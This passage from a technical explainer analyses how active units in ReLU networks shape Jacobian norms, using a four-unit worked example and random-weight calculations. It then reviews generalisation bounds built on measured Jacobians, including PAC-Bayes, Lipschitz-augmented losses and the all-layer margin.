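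All inputs with the same activation pattern share one Jacobian. Novak and colleagues label each unit 0 or 1 to identify the region that an input lies in. They count how many labels change along a path through input space as a rough measure of how quickly the Jacobian varies. Usually only one unit switches when a path crosses from one region to the next, so the two Jacobians differ only by that unit's term. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) uses this fact.

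In the example network, the pre-activations at (−1, −1) are −3, −4, 1 and 5, so units 3 and 4 are active instead of units 1 and 2. The output is 2·1 + 1·5 = 7, the same as at (1, 1). The Jacobian is 2·(−1, 0) + 1·(0, −5) = (−2, −5), with norm √29 ≈ 5.39. The table shows all four regions of the input space.

| Input | Active units | Jacobian | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 and 2 | (3, 4) | 5 |
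| (−1, 1) | 2 and 3 | (−2, 4) | 4.47 |
| (1, −1) | 1 and 4 | (3, −5) | 5.83 |
| (−1, −1) | 3 and 4 | (−2, −5) | 5.39 |

Two units are active in each of the four regions, but the Jacobian norm differs from region to region. The largest of these norms, 5.83, is the network's Lipschitz constant. The product of the weight matrices' spectral norms is 16.9.

The formulas also give f(x) = J(x)x for a network without biases, which Wu and Li (2024) prove in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*. The norm of the Jacobian is therefore at least the length of the output divided by the length of the input, however few units are active. At (1, 1) this ratio is 7/√2 ≈ 4.95, just below the norm of 5. A network that produces equally large scores with fewer active units needs larger or more closely aligned weights in those units.

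### Pairs of active units

For one hidden layer, the Jacobian is W₂D₁W₁. Let wⱼ be the vector of incoming weights of unit j, with one entry wⱼₘ for each input m, and let vⱼ be the vector of its outgoing weights, with one entry vₖⱼ for each output k. The derivative of output k with respect to input m is

Jₖₘ = Σⱼ vₖⱼ wⱼₘ,

where j runs over the active units only. Squaring this sum gives one term for every pair of active units:

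Jₖₘ² = Σᵢ Σⱼ vₖᵢ vₖⱼ wᵢₘ wⱼₘ.

To get the squared Frobenius norm, add this up over all outputs and all inputs. The sum of vₖᵢvₖⱼ over the outputs is the dot product vᵢ·vⱼ, and the sum of wᵢₘwⱼₘ over the inputs is wᵢ·wⱼ. So

‖J‖_F² = Σᵢ Σⱼ (vᵢ·vⱼ)(wᵢ·wⱼ), with i and j running over the active units.

Inactive units add nothing to the squared Jacobian norm. Each active unit paired with itself adds ‖vᵢ‖²‖wᵢ‖², which is never negative, while a pair of different active units can increase or decrease the total. At (−1, −1) in the example, the active units 3 and 4 have perpendicular incoming weights, so their pair terms are zero and the squared norm is 4 + 25 = 29.

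How fast the norm grows with the number of active units depends on the pair terms. Suppose that k units are active and that ‖vⱼ‖‖wⱼ‖ = 1 for each. If all k units have the same incoming and outgoing weights, the squared norm is a sum of k² terms equal to 1, so the norm is k. If their incoming weights are mutually perpendicular, only k of those terms are nonzero and the norm is √k. Cutting the number of active units from 100 to 25 therefore divides the norm by four in the first case and by two in the second.

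Units can also cancel altogether. Take a network with a single input x and two hidden units:

f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1).

When x is below 0, neither unit is active and the slope is 0. Between 0 and 1, one unit is active and the slope is 1. Above 1, both are active and the four pair terms are 1, 1, −1 and −1, which sum to 0, so the slope is 0. Moving from x = 1.5 to x = 0.5 therefore switches a unit off and raises the Jacobian norm from 0 to 1.

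Given the weights, however, the active units do set an upper limit. The norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms, so

‖J‖_F ≤ Σⱼ ‖vⱼ‖‖wⱼ‖, with j running over the active units.

The right-hand side is the path norm from the one-hidden-layer bound, restricted to the active units. At (−1, −1) it is 2 + 5 = 7, compared with 14 for all four units.

In a deeper network, a path from an input to an output is active if every unit on it is active. *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks* (2022) proves that each entry of the Jacobian is the sum, over the active paths between that input and that output, of the product of the weights along the path. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) uses a vector for the products of weights, which are the same for every input, and a separate matrix for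 which paths are active on a particular input. If half the units are active in each of ten hidden layers, only one path in 1,024 is active. A path norm over all paths includes the inactive paths too, but *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) shows that, with suitably matched norms, it can still bound the Lipschitz constant more tightly than a product of layer norms.

### What the count limits

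The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions left after multiplying by it. A layer with k active units passes on at most k independent directions, and later layers can't restore the lost ones. So the rank of the Jacobian is at most the smallest number of active units in any layer.

This links the two norms of the Jacobian. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared stretch factors (the singular values) along a set of perpendicular directions. At most k of these factors are non-zero, and none exceeds the spectral norm, so

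‖J‖_F ≤ √k × ‖J‖.

At (1, 1) in the example, two hidden units are active and the interlayer Jacobian from the input to the hidden units has a spectral norm of 4. Its Frobenius norm is 5, and with two active units it can be at most 4√2 ≈ 5.66.

The inequality limits the gap between average and worst-case sensitivity but does not bound either one, since a single active unit with very large weights gives a very large Jacobian. It also adds little for the input-output Jacobian of a ten-class classifier, which has ten rows and therefore rank at most ten. The number of active units tightens that limit only if some layer has fewer than ten. The number matters more for interlayer Jacobians, which can have hundreds of rows and columns.

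Losing rank does change what a network can do within a region. *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) shows that inputs with the same activation pattern effectively pass through a linear network made up of the active units alone. In one of its examples, the network has three inputs, three outputs and hidden layers with two, one and one active units, so the output can move only along a line within that region. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) measures how many input directions a layer keeps by averaging the rank of the layer's Jacobian over the data. In one of its examples, this average dropped suddenly late in training.

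Dropping inactive rows can also lower the spectral norm of a layer. *Sparsity-aware generalization theory for deep neural networks* (Muthukumar and Sulam, 2023) bounds a layer's output by the spectral norm of its active rows and uses this to derive a generalisation bound. In the example, the active rows at (1, 1) have a spectral norm of 4 and the output weights of those two units have a length of √2. Their product is 5.66, which is much closer to the true Jacobian norm of 5 than 16.9 is. At (−1, −1) the same calculation gives 11.2, about twice the true norm of 5.39, because the output weight of 2 belongs to the unit with the small incoming weight. A product of norms can therefore overstate the sensitivity even with inactive rows removed.

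### Random weights

Before training, when the weights are random, the number of active units has a simple average effect. Suppose that each layer has n units and that every weight is an independent draw with mean 0 and variance 2/n, the usual starting point for ReLU networks. Let u be a small change in the vector that enters a layer. The pre-activation of a unit with incoming weights w changes by w·u, and the square of this averages (2/n)‖u‖². If k units are active, the layer passes on k such changes, so the average squared length of the result is

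k × (2/n)‖u‖² = (2k/n) × ‖u‖².

The same applies to each column of the Jacobian of the layers below, so each layer multiplies the expected squared Frobenius norm by 2k/n. The table shows the effect over ten layers and the weight variance that would bring the factor back to 1.

| Share of units active | Factor per layer for the squared norm | Factor for the norm after ten layers | Variance for a factor of 1 |
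|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1 | 1 | 2/n |
| One quarter | 0.5 | 0.03 | 4/n |
| One tenth | 0.2 | 0.0003 | 10/n |

The usual weight variance, 2/n, includes a factor of 2 to compensate for the half of the units that are inactive on a typical input. Without it, the squared Jacobian norm halves at every layer. *Genus expansion for non-linear random matrix ensembles with applications to neural networks* (2024) gives the average squared singular value as 1/2^L at depth L for a variance of 1/n, and checks the formula against simulations with 500 by 500 matrices. With a variance of 2/n, the average at ten layers is 1, but the paper's next formula shows that the distribution is as uneven as if one direction in 21 carried all of the stretch.

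The calculation treats the masks Dₗ as independent of the weights, although a unit's incoming weights decide whether it is active. In a network without biases, the error averages out. Reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights switches the unit on or off but leaves (w·u)² unchanged, so active units respond as strongly as inactive ones on average. The assumption is less accurate when a raised threshold leaves only a tenth of the units active. The active units are then the ones whose weights line up with the vector entering the layer, so they respond more strongly to changes along that vector. With Gaussian weights, the factor in that direction is about 0.65 instead of 0.2, but it is still 0.2 for changes at right angles to the vector.

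Dadoun, Hayou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks*, assume that each unit is active with probability one half, independently of the other units and the weights. They tested this assumption on random networks with 30 layers of 100 units and found no clear correlation among the units' states or between the states and the weights. In networks of width 256, the spectral norm of the Jacobian vanished exponentially with depth at a weight variance of 0.5/n and exploded at 4/n. At 2/n it grew more slowly than exponentially.

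*Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length* (Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick, 2021) proves that random ReLU networks with a weight variance of 2/n do not, on average, stretch curves of inputs exponentially with depth. Earlier work had claimed that random ReLU networks do, but the paper shows that a published theorem behind the claim was missing a factor of 2. If the network has as many outputs as inputs, the expected length of the output curve is slightly less than that of the input curve. It is also multiplied by about exp(−(5/8) × Σ 1/n), where the sum runs over the hidden layers. This factor is 0.994 for nine hidden layers of 1,000 units.

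A bound from the weight matrices alone would be far larger than the Jacobian norm. A random n × n matrix whose entries have variance 2/n has a spectral norm of about 2.83, so the product of ten such norms is about 33,000. This product would be accurate if each layer mapped the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most, but in random networks these directions are unrelated. Hanin and colleagues find that the typical stretch depends exponentially on depth divided by width, while the worst case depends exponentially on depth.

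Networks can vary a lot around an average of 1. According to *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023), the logarithm of a squared Jacobian entry, suitably scaled, is approximately normal with mean −β/2 and variance β, where β = 5L/n. *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proves a similar result for the response to a change in any fixed input direction. The randomness of the weights contributes 4 of the 5, and chance variation in how many units are active contributes the other 1. For ten layers of 1,000 units, β is 0.05 and most networks are close to the average. For 100 layers of 100 units, β is 5, and the median squared response is only 8% of the mean because a few very sensitive networks raise the mean.

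### Networks with few active units or few weights

Since inactive units save computation, some researchers want networks in which 85% or more are inactive on each input. The table above suggests raising the weight variance to compensate. In *How Controlling the Variance can Improve Training Stability of Sparsely Activated DNNs*, Dent and Tanner (2026) do this for an activation function that is zero up to a threshold, then rises with slope 1, and then stays flat at a cap. Only units on the sloped part pass on changes in their input, so Dent and Tanner set the weight variance to 1/n divided by the share of units on that part.

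Training can fail even when the average factor is right. *Deep Neural Network Initialization with Sparsity Inducing Activations* (2024) tested ReLUs with a raised threshold and no cap. Although the variance met this condition, training failed once the threshold was high enough, in experiments with one run per setting. In such a network, if the pre-activations in one layer happen to be slightly too large, more units exceed the threshold, the factor rises above 1, and the next layer's pre-activations are larger still. Capping the activation's output limits this growth.

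Even with the cap, small errors in the pre-activation variance build up. Dent and Tanner calculate that, with 85% of units inactive and a variance of 1, raising the variance by 0.01 raises the factor per layer by about 0.006, which would nearly double the squared norm over 100 layers. They recommend starting with a variance of 3, and with larger variances they could train fully connected and convolutional networks more consistently with up to 90% of units inactive. At a variance of 3, raising the variance by 0.01 raises the factor by only 0.002. But a 1% change is then three times as large in absolute terms, so it affects the factor as much as it does at a variance of 1. The training results are therefore better evidence for a larger starting variance than this part of the theory.

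Pruning removes individual weights permanently, whereas inactive units switch off whole rows only on particular inputs, but the arithmetic is similar. Dadoun and colleagues show that removing a random share s of the weights at initialisation shrinks the Jacobian's spectral norm in proportion to (1 − s)^(L/2), where L is the number of layers. Removing 90% of the weights from a ten-layer network therefore reduces the norm by a factor of 100,000. Multiplying the remaining weights by 1/√(1 − s), about 3.2 here, reverses this reduction.

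Removing the smallest weights instead requires a different rescaling. The largest tenth of a set of Gaussian weights holds about 44% of the total squared weight, so if only those are kept, multiplying them by about 1.5 is enough. As with active units, the number of weights kept matters less than their share of the total squared weight. In experiments on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, Dadoun and colleagues found that rescaling made randomly pruned networks much easier to train.

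Their proofs cover fully connected networks of fixed depth as the width goes to infinity. More recently, Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, write the Jacobian of a random convolutional network as the same kind of alternating product and prove that, with high probability, the norm of the output's gradient is at least some constant. They assume that for any pre-activation r, the activation function has a slope well away from zero at r or at −r. This condition plays the same role as having half the units active. The ReLU meets it, but the proof excludes the ReLU because it also requires a smooth activation function. They conjecture that the result extends to the ReLU.

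These results apply to networks with random weights. Training makes weights depend on one another, and Dadoun and colleagues prove stability only for very weak correlations between weights. When they simulated strongly correlated weights, the states of the units were clearly no longer independent, so the factor 2k/n may not hold after training.

### Dead units

A unit that is inactive on one input may contribute to the Jacobian on another. Unit 4 in the example contributes nothing at (1, 1) but most of the Jacobian at (−1, −1). A *dead unit* is inactive on every input in the data, so it never contributes to the outputs or the Jacobians there, but its weights still count towards the weight norms.

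If both coordinates of every input in the data are positive, as with pixel brightness, then units 3 and 4 are dead. Deleting them has the following effect.

| Measure | All four units | Units 3 and 4 deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Product of Frobenius norms | 18.9 | 7.1 |
| Product of spectral norms | 16.9 | 5.7 |
| Path norm | 14 | 7 |
| Jacobian norm on the data | 5 | 5 |

The product of the spectral norms can exceed the Jacobian norm by any amount. Changing the incoming weight of unit 4 from −5 to −5,000 raises the product to about 13,000 without changing any output on the data. At (−1, −1), however, the output rises from 7 to 5,002. The Jacobian norm on the data does not reflect this change, which is harmless as long as new inputs also have positive coordinates.

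*Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) calls a unit stably unactivated if it is inactive on every possible input. Units in the second hidden layer and beyond receive only zeros and positive numbers, so a unit whose incoming weights and bias are all negative can never become active. With random weights, a unit in these layers is stably unactivated with probability at least 1/2^(1+m), where m is the width of the previous layer. This bound is one in 2,048 for a width of 10 and about 4 × 10⁻³¹ for a width of 100, so all-negative weights and biases should hardly ever produce stably unactivated units in wide networks.

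Training can produce dead units. If an update pushes a unit's pre-activations below zero on the whole training set, the unit tends to stay inactive because it receives no gradient. Deleting dead units before computing the weight norms removes their contribution without changing the function on the training data. Units that are inactive on most inputs can't generally be deleted in this way, because a network may have only a tenth of its units active on each input and still need every unit for some input.

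## Can Jacobians measured on the training data replace the product of weight norms?

In random networks, and in trained networks on most real inputs, the product of the spectral norms overstates the sensitivity because the directions that successive layers stretch most do not line up. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds for Deep Networks via Generalizing Noise-Resilience*, trained an 11-layer ReLU network, 1,280 units wide, on 4,096 MNIST digits. Its weight matrices had spectral norms of about 2, so a signal could have doubled in length at every layer. By the tenth layer, this limit was at least 100 times the signal's actual length. The norms of the interlayer Jacobians were also far smaller than the corresponding products of spectral norms.

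Measured Jacobians cannot simply replace the product of weight norms in a generalisation bound, because the bound concerns new inputs, where nobody has measured the Jacobian. In the four-unit network, changing one weight of a dead unit to −5,000 left the Jacobian on the data unchanged but made it enormous elsewhere. A proof of a bound based on measured Jacobians must therefore show that new inputs rarely fall in such regions. The attempts since 2016 differ mainly in how they do this and what they give up to do it.

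### Small Jacobians around every training input

Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, require the Jacobian to be small in a whole neighbourhood of each training input. Their argument cuts the space of labelled inputs into K cells. Suppose that whenever a new example falls into the same cell as a training example, the network gets both right or both wrong. The generalisation gap then depends only on how evenly the training examples sample the cells, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

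gap ≤ √( (2K log 2 + 2 log(1/δ)) / n ).

The network affects this bound only through the size of the cells. Suppose moving any training input by up to r does not change its predicted label. Then balls of radius r/2, split by label, are small enough to serve as cells.

The Jacobian supplies r. Before the predicted label changes, two scores have to tie, and for that the vector of scores must move by at least the output margin divided by √2. If the Jacobian's spectral norm is at most J everywhere within distance r of the training input, the scores move at most J times as far as the input does. So

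r ≥ (output margin) / (√2 × J).

(Sokolić and colleagues multiply by √2 where this formula divides, which can't be right. Take a network with one input x and the two scores x and −x. At x = 1 its margin is 2, its Jacobian norm is √2, and the label changes at a distance of 1, as the formula above gives.)

In the four-unit network, a ball of radius less than 1 around (1, 1) stays inside one region, so J is 5. A larger ball reaches a region where the norm is 5.83. Both values are well below the product of the spectral norms, 16.9. The bound does not include depth or width, and it holds for sigmoid units, pooling layers and residual networks as well as for plain ReLU networks.

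The cost is the number of cells. If the data lie on a k-dimensional surface, covering it takes up to (2M/r)^k balls, where M is a constant that describes the surface. With c classes, the main term of the bound becomes

√( log 2 × c × 2^(k+1) × (M/r)^k / n ).

For ten classes, 50,000 examples and M = r, this is 0.53 when k is 10 and 17 when k is 20. The growth is now exponential in the dimension of the data rather than the depth of the network. Halving the Jacobian norm doubles r, which cuts the number of cells by a factor of 2^k. But the paper admits that r cannot be computed for a real network, and in practice it uses the theorem as a reason to penalise the Jacobian during training.

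### Noise that dies out on the way up

A bound can avoid the dimension of the data by asking how the network reacts to noise in its own layers instead of in its input. Arora, Ge and colleagues did this in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (2018). As Nagarajan and Kolter describe it, the main condition concerns a quantity called the interlayer cushion. Take the output a of some layer and the Jacobian J from there to a higher layer. The cushion is

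‖Ja‖ / (‖J‖_F × ‖a‖).

The cushion is large if the signal a points along directions that the higher layers stretch strongly. Random noise in a layer of width h spreads over all directions, so J typically stretches it by only ‖J‖_F/√h. With a width of 1,000 and a cushion of 0.3, the layers above stretch the signal about 9.5 times as much as the noise, so the noise becomes smaller relative to the signal.

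This calculation holds the activation pattern fixed, so a further condition, interlayer smoothness, requires the higher layer's output under noise to be nearly the same whether or not the units can switch states.

A network that tolerates noise also tolerates rounding and simplification of its weights. Arora and colleagues use this to build a compressed network that can be described in far fewer bits. Few networks have such short descriptions, so a generalisation bound for them is easy to prove. However, the bound covers only the compressed network, not the original network's performance on new data, because the cushions were measured only on training inputs. The PAC-Bayes bound in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, which uses conditions on interlayer Jacobians, has a similar limitation because it covers a network with random noise in its weights, not the trained network.

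### Carrying the conditions over to new data

Nagarajan and Kolter set out to prove a bound for the original network. They use the same PAC-Bayes set-up but centre the fixed distribution on the random starting weights, so the divergence depends on how far the weights moved in training instead of on their size.

The 2017 PAC-Bayes proof required most draws of the noise to be harmless on all inputs at once, so it had to use the product of the spectral norms. Nagarajan and Kolter require only that, for each input, most draws are harmless, and the harmful draws can differ from input to input.

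With the input fixed, the effect of the noise is easy to compute. Add a Gaussian matrix U with standard deviation s to the weight matrix of layer i. If no unit switches, the pre-activation of a unit in a higher layer changes by

(the unit's row of the Jacobian from layer i) × U × (the output of layer i − 1).

The change in the output is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of s times the length of the Jacobian row times the length of the layer's input. In the four-unit network at (1, 1), noise in the first layer gives a standard deviation of √2 × √2 × s = 2s. Noise in the output layer gives 5s, because the hidden layer's output (3, 4, 0, 0) has length 5. Together they give √(2² + 5²) × s, or about 5.4s, whereas the formula with the product of spectral norms allows roughly 70s.

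The theorem therefore imposes the following conditions on every training input:

- the output of each hidden layer has a small norm;
- the Jacobian from any layer to any higher one has short rows and a small spectral norm;
- every pre-activation in the network is at least some distance p away from zero.

Row lengths matter because each unit's response to the noise depends on its own row. The spectral norms limit how much the noise changes the Jacobians.

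The proof has to derive the same conditions on new data, because assuming them would be circular. It does so one group of properties at a time, from the bottom layer up. If an input satisfies the conditions for all layers below layer i, noise hardly changes the properties of layer i at that input. Suppose, for example, that the norm of the layer's output is at most α on every training input. For the noisy network, the norm is then at most 1.5α on those inputs. The PAC-Bayes bound implies that it also stays below 1.5α on nearly all new inputs. Since noise hardly changes the norm on these inputs either, the norm for the trained network stays below 2α. The proof uses this weaker condition in the next step.

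Each step adds one PAC-Bayes term to the share of new inputs that may violate some condition. There are at most four groups of properties per layer, so the total is proportional to the depth. The last property is the margin, and the result is

test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + L × √h × T × ‖W − W⁰‖_F / √n,

without constants and logarithms. Here ‖W − W⁰‖_F is the distance that all the weights together moved from their starting values, and T is the largest of five terms built from the conditions. One of them keeps the output within the margin. It equals

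One measure based on Jacobians is (1/(√h γ)) × Σᵢ (row length of the Jacobian from layer i to the output) × (norm of the output of layer i − 1).

The term for the pre-activations has the same form, but with the smallest pre-activation p in place of γ and the sum computed for the worst hidden layer. The remaining three terms limit the changes in the layer norms and in the Jacobians. None of the terms contains a product of spectral norms.

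### Why switching units cause trouble

The condition on pre-activations is needed because the formula for the effect of noise assumes a fixed activation pattern. In the four-unit network at the input (0.001, 1), unit 3 has a pre-activation of −0.001 and is inactive. Changing its second incoming weight from 0 to 0.01 raises the pre-activation to 0.009, which activates the unit and changes the Jacobian from (3, 4) to (1, 4.02).

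A unit that noise has only just switched on contributes almost nothing to the output. In a deeper network, though, the switch also changes the Jacobian, so noise from the layers below passes through a Jacobian that was not measured and may be much larger than the measured one. This change can cause more units to switch in the layers above. If all pre-activations are far enough from zero, the noise is too weak to switch any unit, and the measured Jacobians stay valid.

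Real networks always have some pre-activations close to zero. A ten-layer network of width 40, run on 4,096 examples, produces about 1.6 million pre-activations. If their values are spread smoothly around zero with a typical size of 1, the smallest will be around 10⁻⁶. The same reasoning suggests that more data would make the bound worse, because the smallest value shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the larger sample otherwise tightens the bound only by a factor of √n.

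### What the bound gives in practice

Nagarajan and Kolter computed the terms in their bound for networks of width 40, each trained on 4,096 MNIST digits until it classified 99% of them with a margin of at least 10. Apart from the pre-activation term, the terms mostly lay between 1 and 100 and grew with depth D like 1.57^D. The corresponding term from the 2017 PAC-Bayes bound, which contains a product of spectral norms, grew like 2.15^D and reached values between 10³ and 10⁵.

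The complete bound was still orders of magnitude larger than the earlier bounds at most depths, because the pre-activation term is so large. It was smaller at 28 layers, where the difference between the two growth rates amounts to a factor of about 6,600. This result is weaker evidence than the trend, since the usual training method was unstable at 28 layers and these networks needed a different one, which stopped at 95% training accuracy. The formula has no explicit exponential in the depth, but the measured Jacobian norms that go into it still grow exponentially, though more slowly. A quantity that grows like 1.57^D reaches about 300,000 at 28 layers.

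To see how much the smallest pre-activations inflate the term, they recomputed it with the worst cases left out. Without the 5% of training examples that had the smallest pre-activations, it was about 10⁴, orders of magnitude below its true value. Leaving out the half of each layer's units with the smallest pre-activations brought it down to about 10². These variants are not valid bounds, but they show that the smallest pre-activations make the term so large. At a width of 1,280, the smallest pre-activation was so close to zero that the computer rounded it to zero, so the bound was undefined.

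Nagarajan and Kolter attribute their bound's dependence on the smallest pre-activation to their choice of conditions, not to the method of carrying conditions from training data to new data. A better set of conditions would let a small share of the units switch on or off, as the two earlier papers on noise do. Muthukumar and Sulam's sparsity-aware bound also avoids the dependence on the smallest pre-activation.

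### Building the conditions into the loss

Wei and Ma (2019), in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, reach a similar bound through Rademacher complexity. They start from the problem that the standard theorems need a class of networks fixed before the data is seen, whereas the class of networks with small Jacobians on the training set depends on that set.

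Their solution is to put the conditions into the loss. Let z be the ordinary loss on an example, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The augmented loss is

1 − (1 − z) × (product of indicators),

with one indicator for the norm of each layer's output and one for the Jacobian between each pair of layers. An indicator equals 1 while its quantity is at or below a limit κ, then falls in a straight line, and reaches 0 at 2κ. If the limit for some Jacobian is 5 and its norm at an input is 7.5, the indicator is 0.5, and a loss of 0.2 becomes 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

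Wei and Ma set each limit to the largest value that occurs on the training data. Every indicator is then 1 on that data, so the augmented training loss equals the ordinary one. On new data, the augmented loss is never lower than the ordinary loss. Any bound on the gap in the augmented loss therefore also bounds the gap in the ordinary loss.

The augmented loss also has a much lower capacity. In the proof of Bartlett and colleagues' bound, the error from approximating one weight matrix can grow by the product of the later layers' spectral norms. The augmented loss avoids this product because its indicators flatten the loss to 1 at inputs where the later layers are very steep. Its worst-case steepness is therefore polynomial in the limits.

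The augmented loss uses indicators that limit the Jacobians between all pairs of layers. The first attempt limited only the derivative of the final loss with respect to each layer, but that derivative is a complicated function of all the layers in between, so the indicators could change abruptly and make the augmented loss steep again. With limits on all pairs, the change in a long product of Jacobians can be written as a sum of terms that each change one factor, and the limits bound the factors on either side of it.

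For a network that classifies all its training examples correctly with margin at least γ, the simplified theorem states, up to logarithms and constants,

test error ≤ [ (J/γ + L³J²) × A × S₁ + L²J × S₂ ] / √n + L × √(log(1/δ)/n).

Here J is the largest spectral norm of any interlayer Jacobian on the training data, and A is the largest norm of any input or layer output on the same data. Both are taken to be at least 1. S₁ combines the lengths of the units' incoming weight vectors across layers, using the same 2/3 powers as Bartlett and colleagues' measure. S₂ combines the sums of the absolute values of each layer's weights in the same way.

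Depth now enters the bound polynomially instead of exponentially, but the polynomial factor can still be large. With J = 1, L³J² is 1,000 for ten layers, about the same as the product 2¹⁰. At 50 layers, it is much smaller than the product, at 125,000 compared with about 10¹⁵. The full theorem is tighter because it sums the norms of all the interlayer Jacobians instead of using the largest.

The bound also still depends on the norms of the weight matrices. In a random 1,000 by 1,000 matrix whose entries have variance 1/1,000, the absolute values of the entries add up to about 25,000. For ten such layers and 50,000 examples, the term with S₂ is about 360,000 even if J is 1. The full theorem uses the norms of the differences between the weights and reference matrices, such as their starting values, which makes the term smaller if training changes only a few weights.

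The theorem also requires a smooth activation function, which is how it avoids the smallest pre-activation. If the slope of the activation function can't jump, a small amount of noise changes the Jacobian only slightly, wherever the pre-activations lie. The price is an extra factor of the Jacobian norm, which shows up as J² in the formula, and a dependence on how fast the slope changes. A smooth imitation of the ReLU is

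(1/β) × log(1 + exp(βz)),

whose slope changes at a rate of up to β/4. A larger β gives a closer imitation and a larger bound. For the ReLU itself, Wei and Ma sketch a version of their proof that again needs pre-activations away from zero.

They found that the main quantity in the bound, the sum of layer norms times Jacobian norms divided by the margin, was far larger in a 16-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation than in one trained with it. Batch normalisation rescales each layer's values during training, and networks without it usually generalise worse, so the quantity was at least larger where generalisation is usually worse. In another measurement on a network without batch normalisation, the complexity measure did not grow exponentially with depth. They also penalised Jacobians during training, and test error fell.

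### A margin that covers every layer

*Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification* (Wei and Ma, 2021) replaces the ordinary margin, which depends only on the output, with one that covers all layers. This makes the proof much shorter and extends it to the ReLU.

Let the layers compute f₁, f₂ and so on up to f_L, and write aᵢ for the output of layer i, with a₀ as the input x. Disturb every layer at once by adding a vector δᵢ to its output, scaled by the length of the layer's input:

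aᵢ = fᵢ(aᵢ₋₁) + δᵢ × ‖aᵢ₋₁‖.

The *all-layer margin* m is the smallest value of √(Σ‖δᵢ‖²) that makes the network misclassify the example, or zero if the network already misclassifies it. For example, suppose a chain of ten layers each doubles a single number, and the sign of the output determines the class. An input of 1 gives an output of 1,024. To bring the output to zero, some layer has to multiply by 0 instead of 2, which takes a δ of −2. The all-layer margin is therefore 2, and it would still be 2 with a hundred layers.

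If the network fits the training data perfectly, then up to logarithms, constants and a small remainder,

test error ≤ (Σᵢ Cᵢ / √n) × √(average of 1/m² over the training examples),

where Cᵢ measures the capacity of layer i and usually grows with the norm of its weight matrix. The capacities of the layers add up here instead of multiplying.

Suppose each layer fᵢ is replaced by a function gᵢ whose output differs from that of fᵢ by at most εᵢ times the length of the input. Suppose also that some disturbances δᵢ make the original network misclassify an example. In the new network, each δᵢ can be adjusted to make up for the difference between fᵢ and gᵢ at that layer. All the hidden layers then take the same values as before, so the new network makes the same mistake. Each disturbance has changed by at most εᵢ, so the all-layer margin has changed by at most √(Σεᵢ²). Because the adjusted disturbance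 cancels the error from replacing a layer at that same layer, the error never passes through the later layers.

This argument uses no derivatives, so it applies to the ReLU unchanged. The margin now accounts for the sensitivity of the later layers, because small disturbances are enough to cause a misclassification in a network that strongly amplifies small changes. For smooth activations, Wei and Ma prove that 1/m is at most a polynomial in the Jacobian norms, the layer norms and the inverse of the output margin. They also derive a bound for ReLU networks that does not contain the inverse of the smallest pre-activation.

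Averaging over examples helps too. If 99% of the training examples have a margin of 1 and the rest have a margin of 0.1, the square root in the bound is about 1.4. A bound that depends on the worst example would be ten times as large as if every margin were 1.

The all-layer margin is hard to compute exactly, however. A search for perturbations that make the network misclassify may miss the smallest ones, so it can overestimate the margin and make the bound look better than it is. A guaranteed value requires using Jacobian norms, which bring in the polynomial factors.

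### Shaping the noise with the parameter Jacobian

The PAC-Bayes proofs above add equally strong noise to every weight. In January 2026 Yi and colleagues turned the choice of noise into an optimisation problem, based on the parameter Jacobian. They look for a *sensitivity matrix* S such that changing the weights by any vector u changes no score by more than ‖Su‖. Given S, the covariance matrix of the noise that minimises their limit on the divergence is

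R = (I + c SᵀS)⁻¹, with c ≈ 65 × (sum of squared weights) / γ².

The noise variance along a direction that S stretches by a factor a is 1/(1 + ca²) times the variance along a direction that does not affect the output. If ca² is 99, the ratio is 1%.

At a given input, the parameter Jacobian for one layer has one row per class. With ten classes and a million weights in the layer, at most ten independent directions in weight space affect the scores, to a first approximation. The improved bound for fully connected networks builds S from these directions, which is how the number of classes replaces the width.

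But Yi and colleagues take only the directions from the Jacobian. For the strength of the response along them, they use the largest input length times the product of the other layers' spectral norms, so the product remains in their bound. They remark that S could depend on the data, which would be the natural place to use measured Jacobians, but they keep the worst case for simplicity.

The other improvements are smaller. The bound no longer has a logarithmic factor in depth and width. For convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position of an image, it counts the filter's squared weights once instead of once per position.

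Building S from a few directions requires a further assumption, because the same S has to work for all inputs and the parameter Jacobian changes between inputs. In the four-unit network, the output responds only to the incoming weights of units 1 and 2 at (1, 1), and only to those of units 3 and 4 at (−1, −1). An S built from the single direction at (1, 1) would therefore allow full noise in weights that affect the output at (−1, −1). Yi and colleagues state that each bound is valid for networks whose response to weight changes fits the chosen S, and that other networks need an S that treats all the weights in a layer alike. With that S, the bound grows in proportion to the width. For ten layers of 1,000 units, it is about ten times larger than the 2017 PAC-Bayes bound, ignoring constants.

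## Do networks with few active units have lower capacity?

At any one input, a ReLU network gives the same output as the smaller network made up of its active units. But different inputs can activate different units, so a network with only 100 of its 10,000 hidden units active at each input may have more capacity than a layer of 100. The four-unit network never has more than two units active at once, but it needs all four because it uses units 1 and 2 at (1, 1) and units 3 and 4 at (−1, −1).

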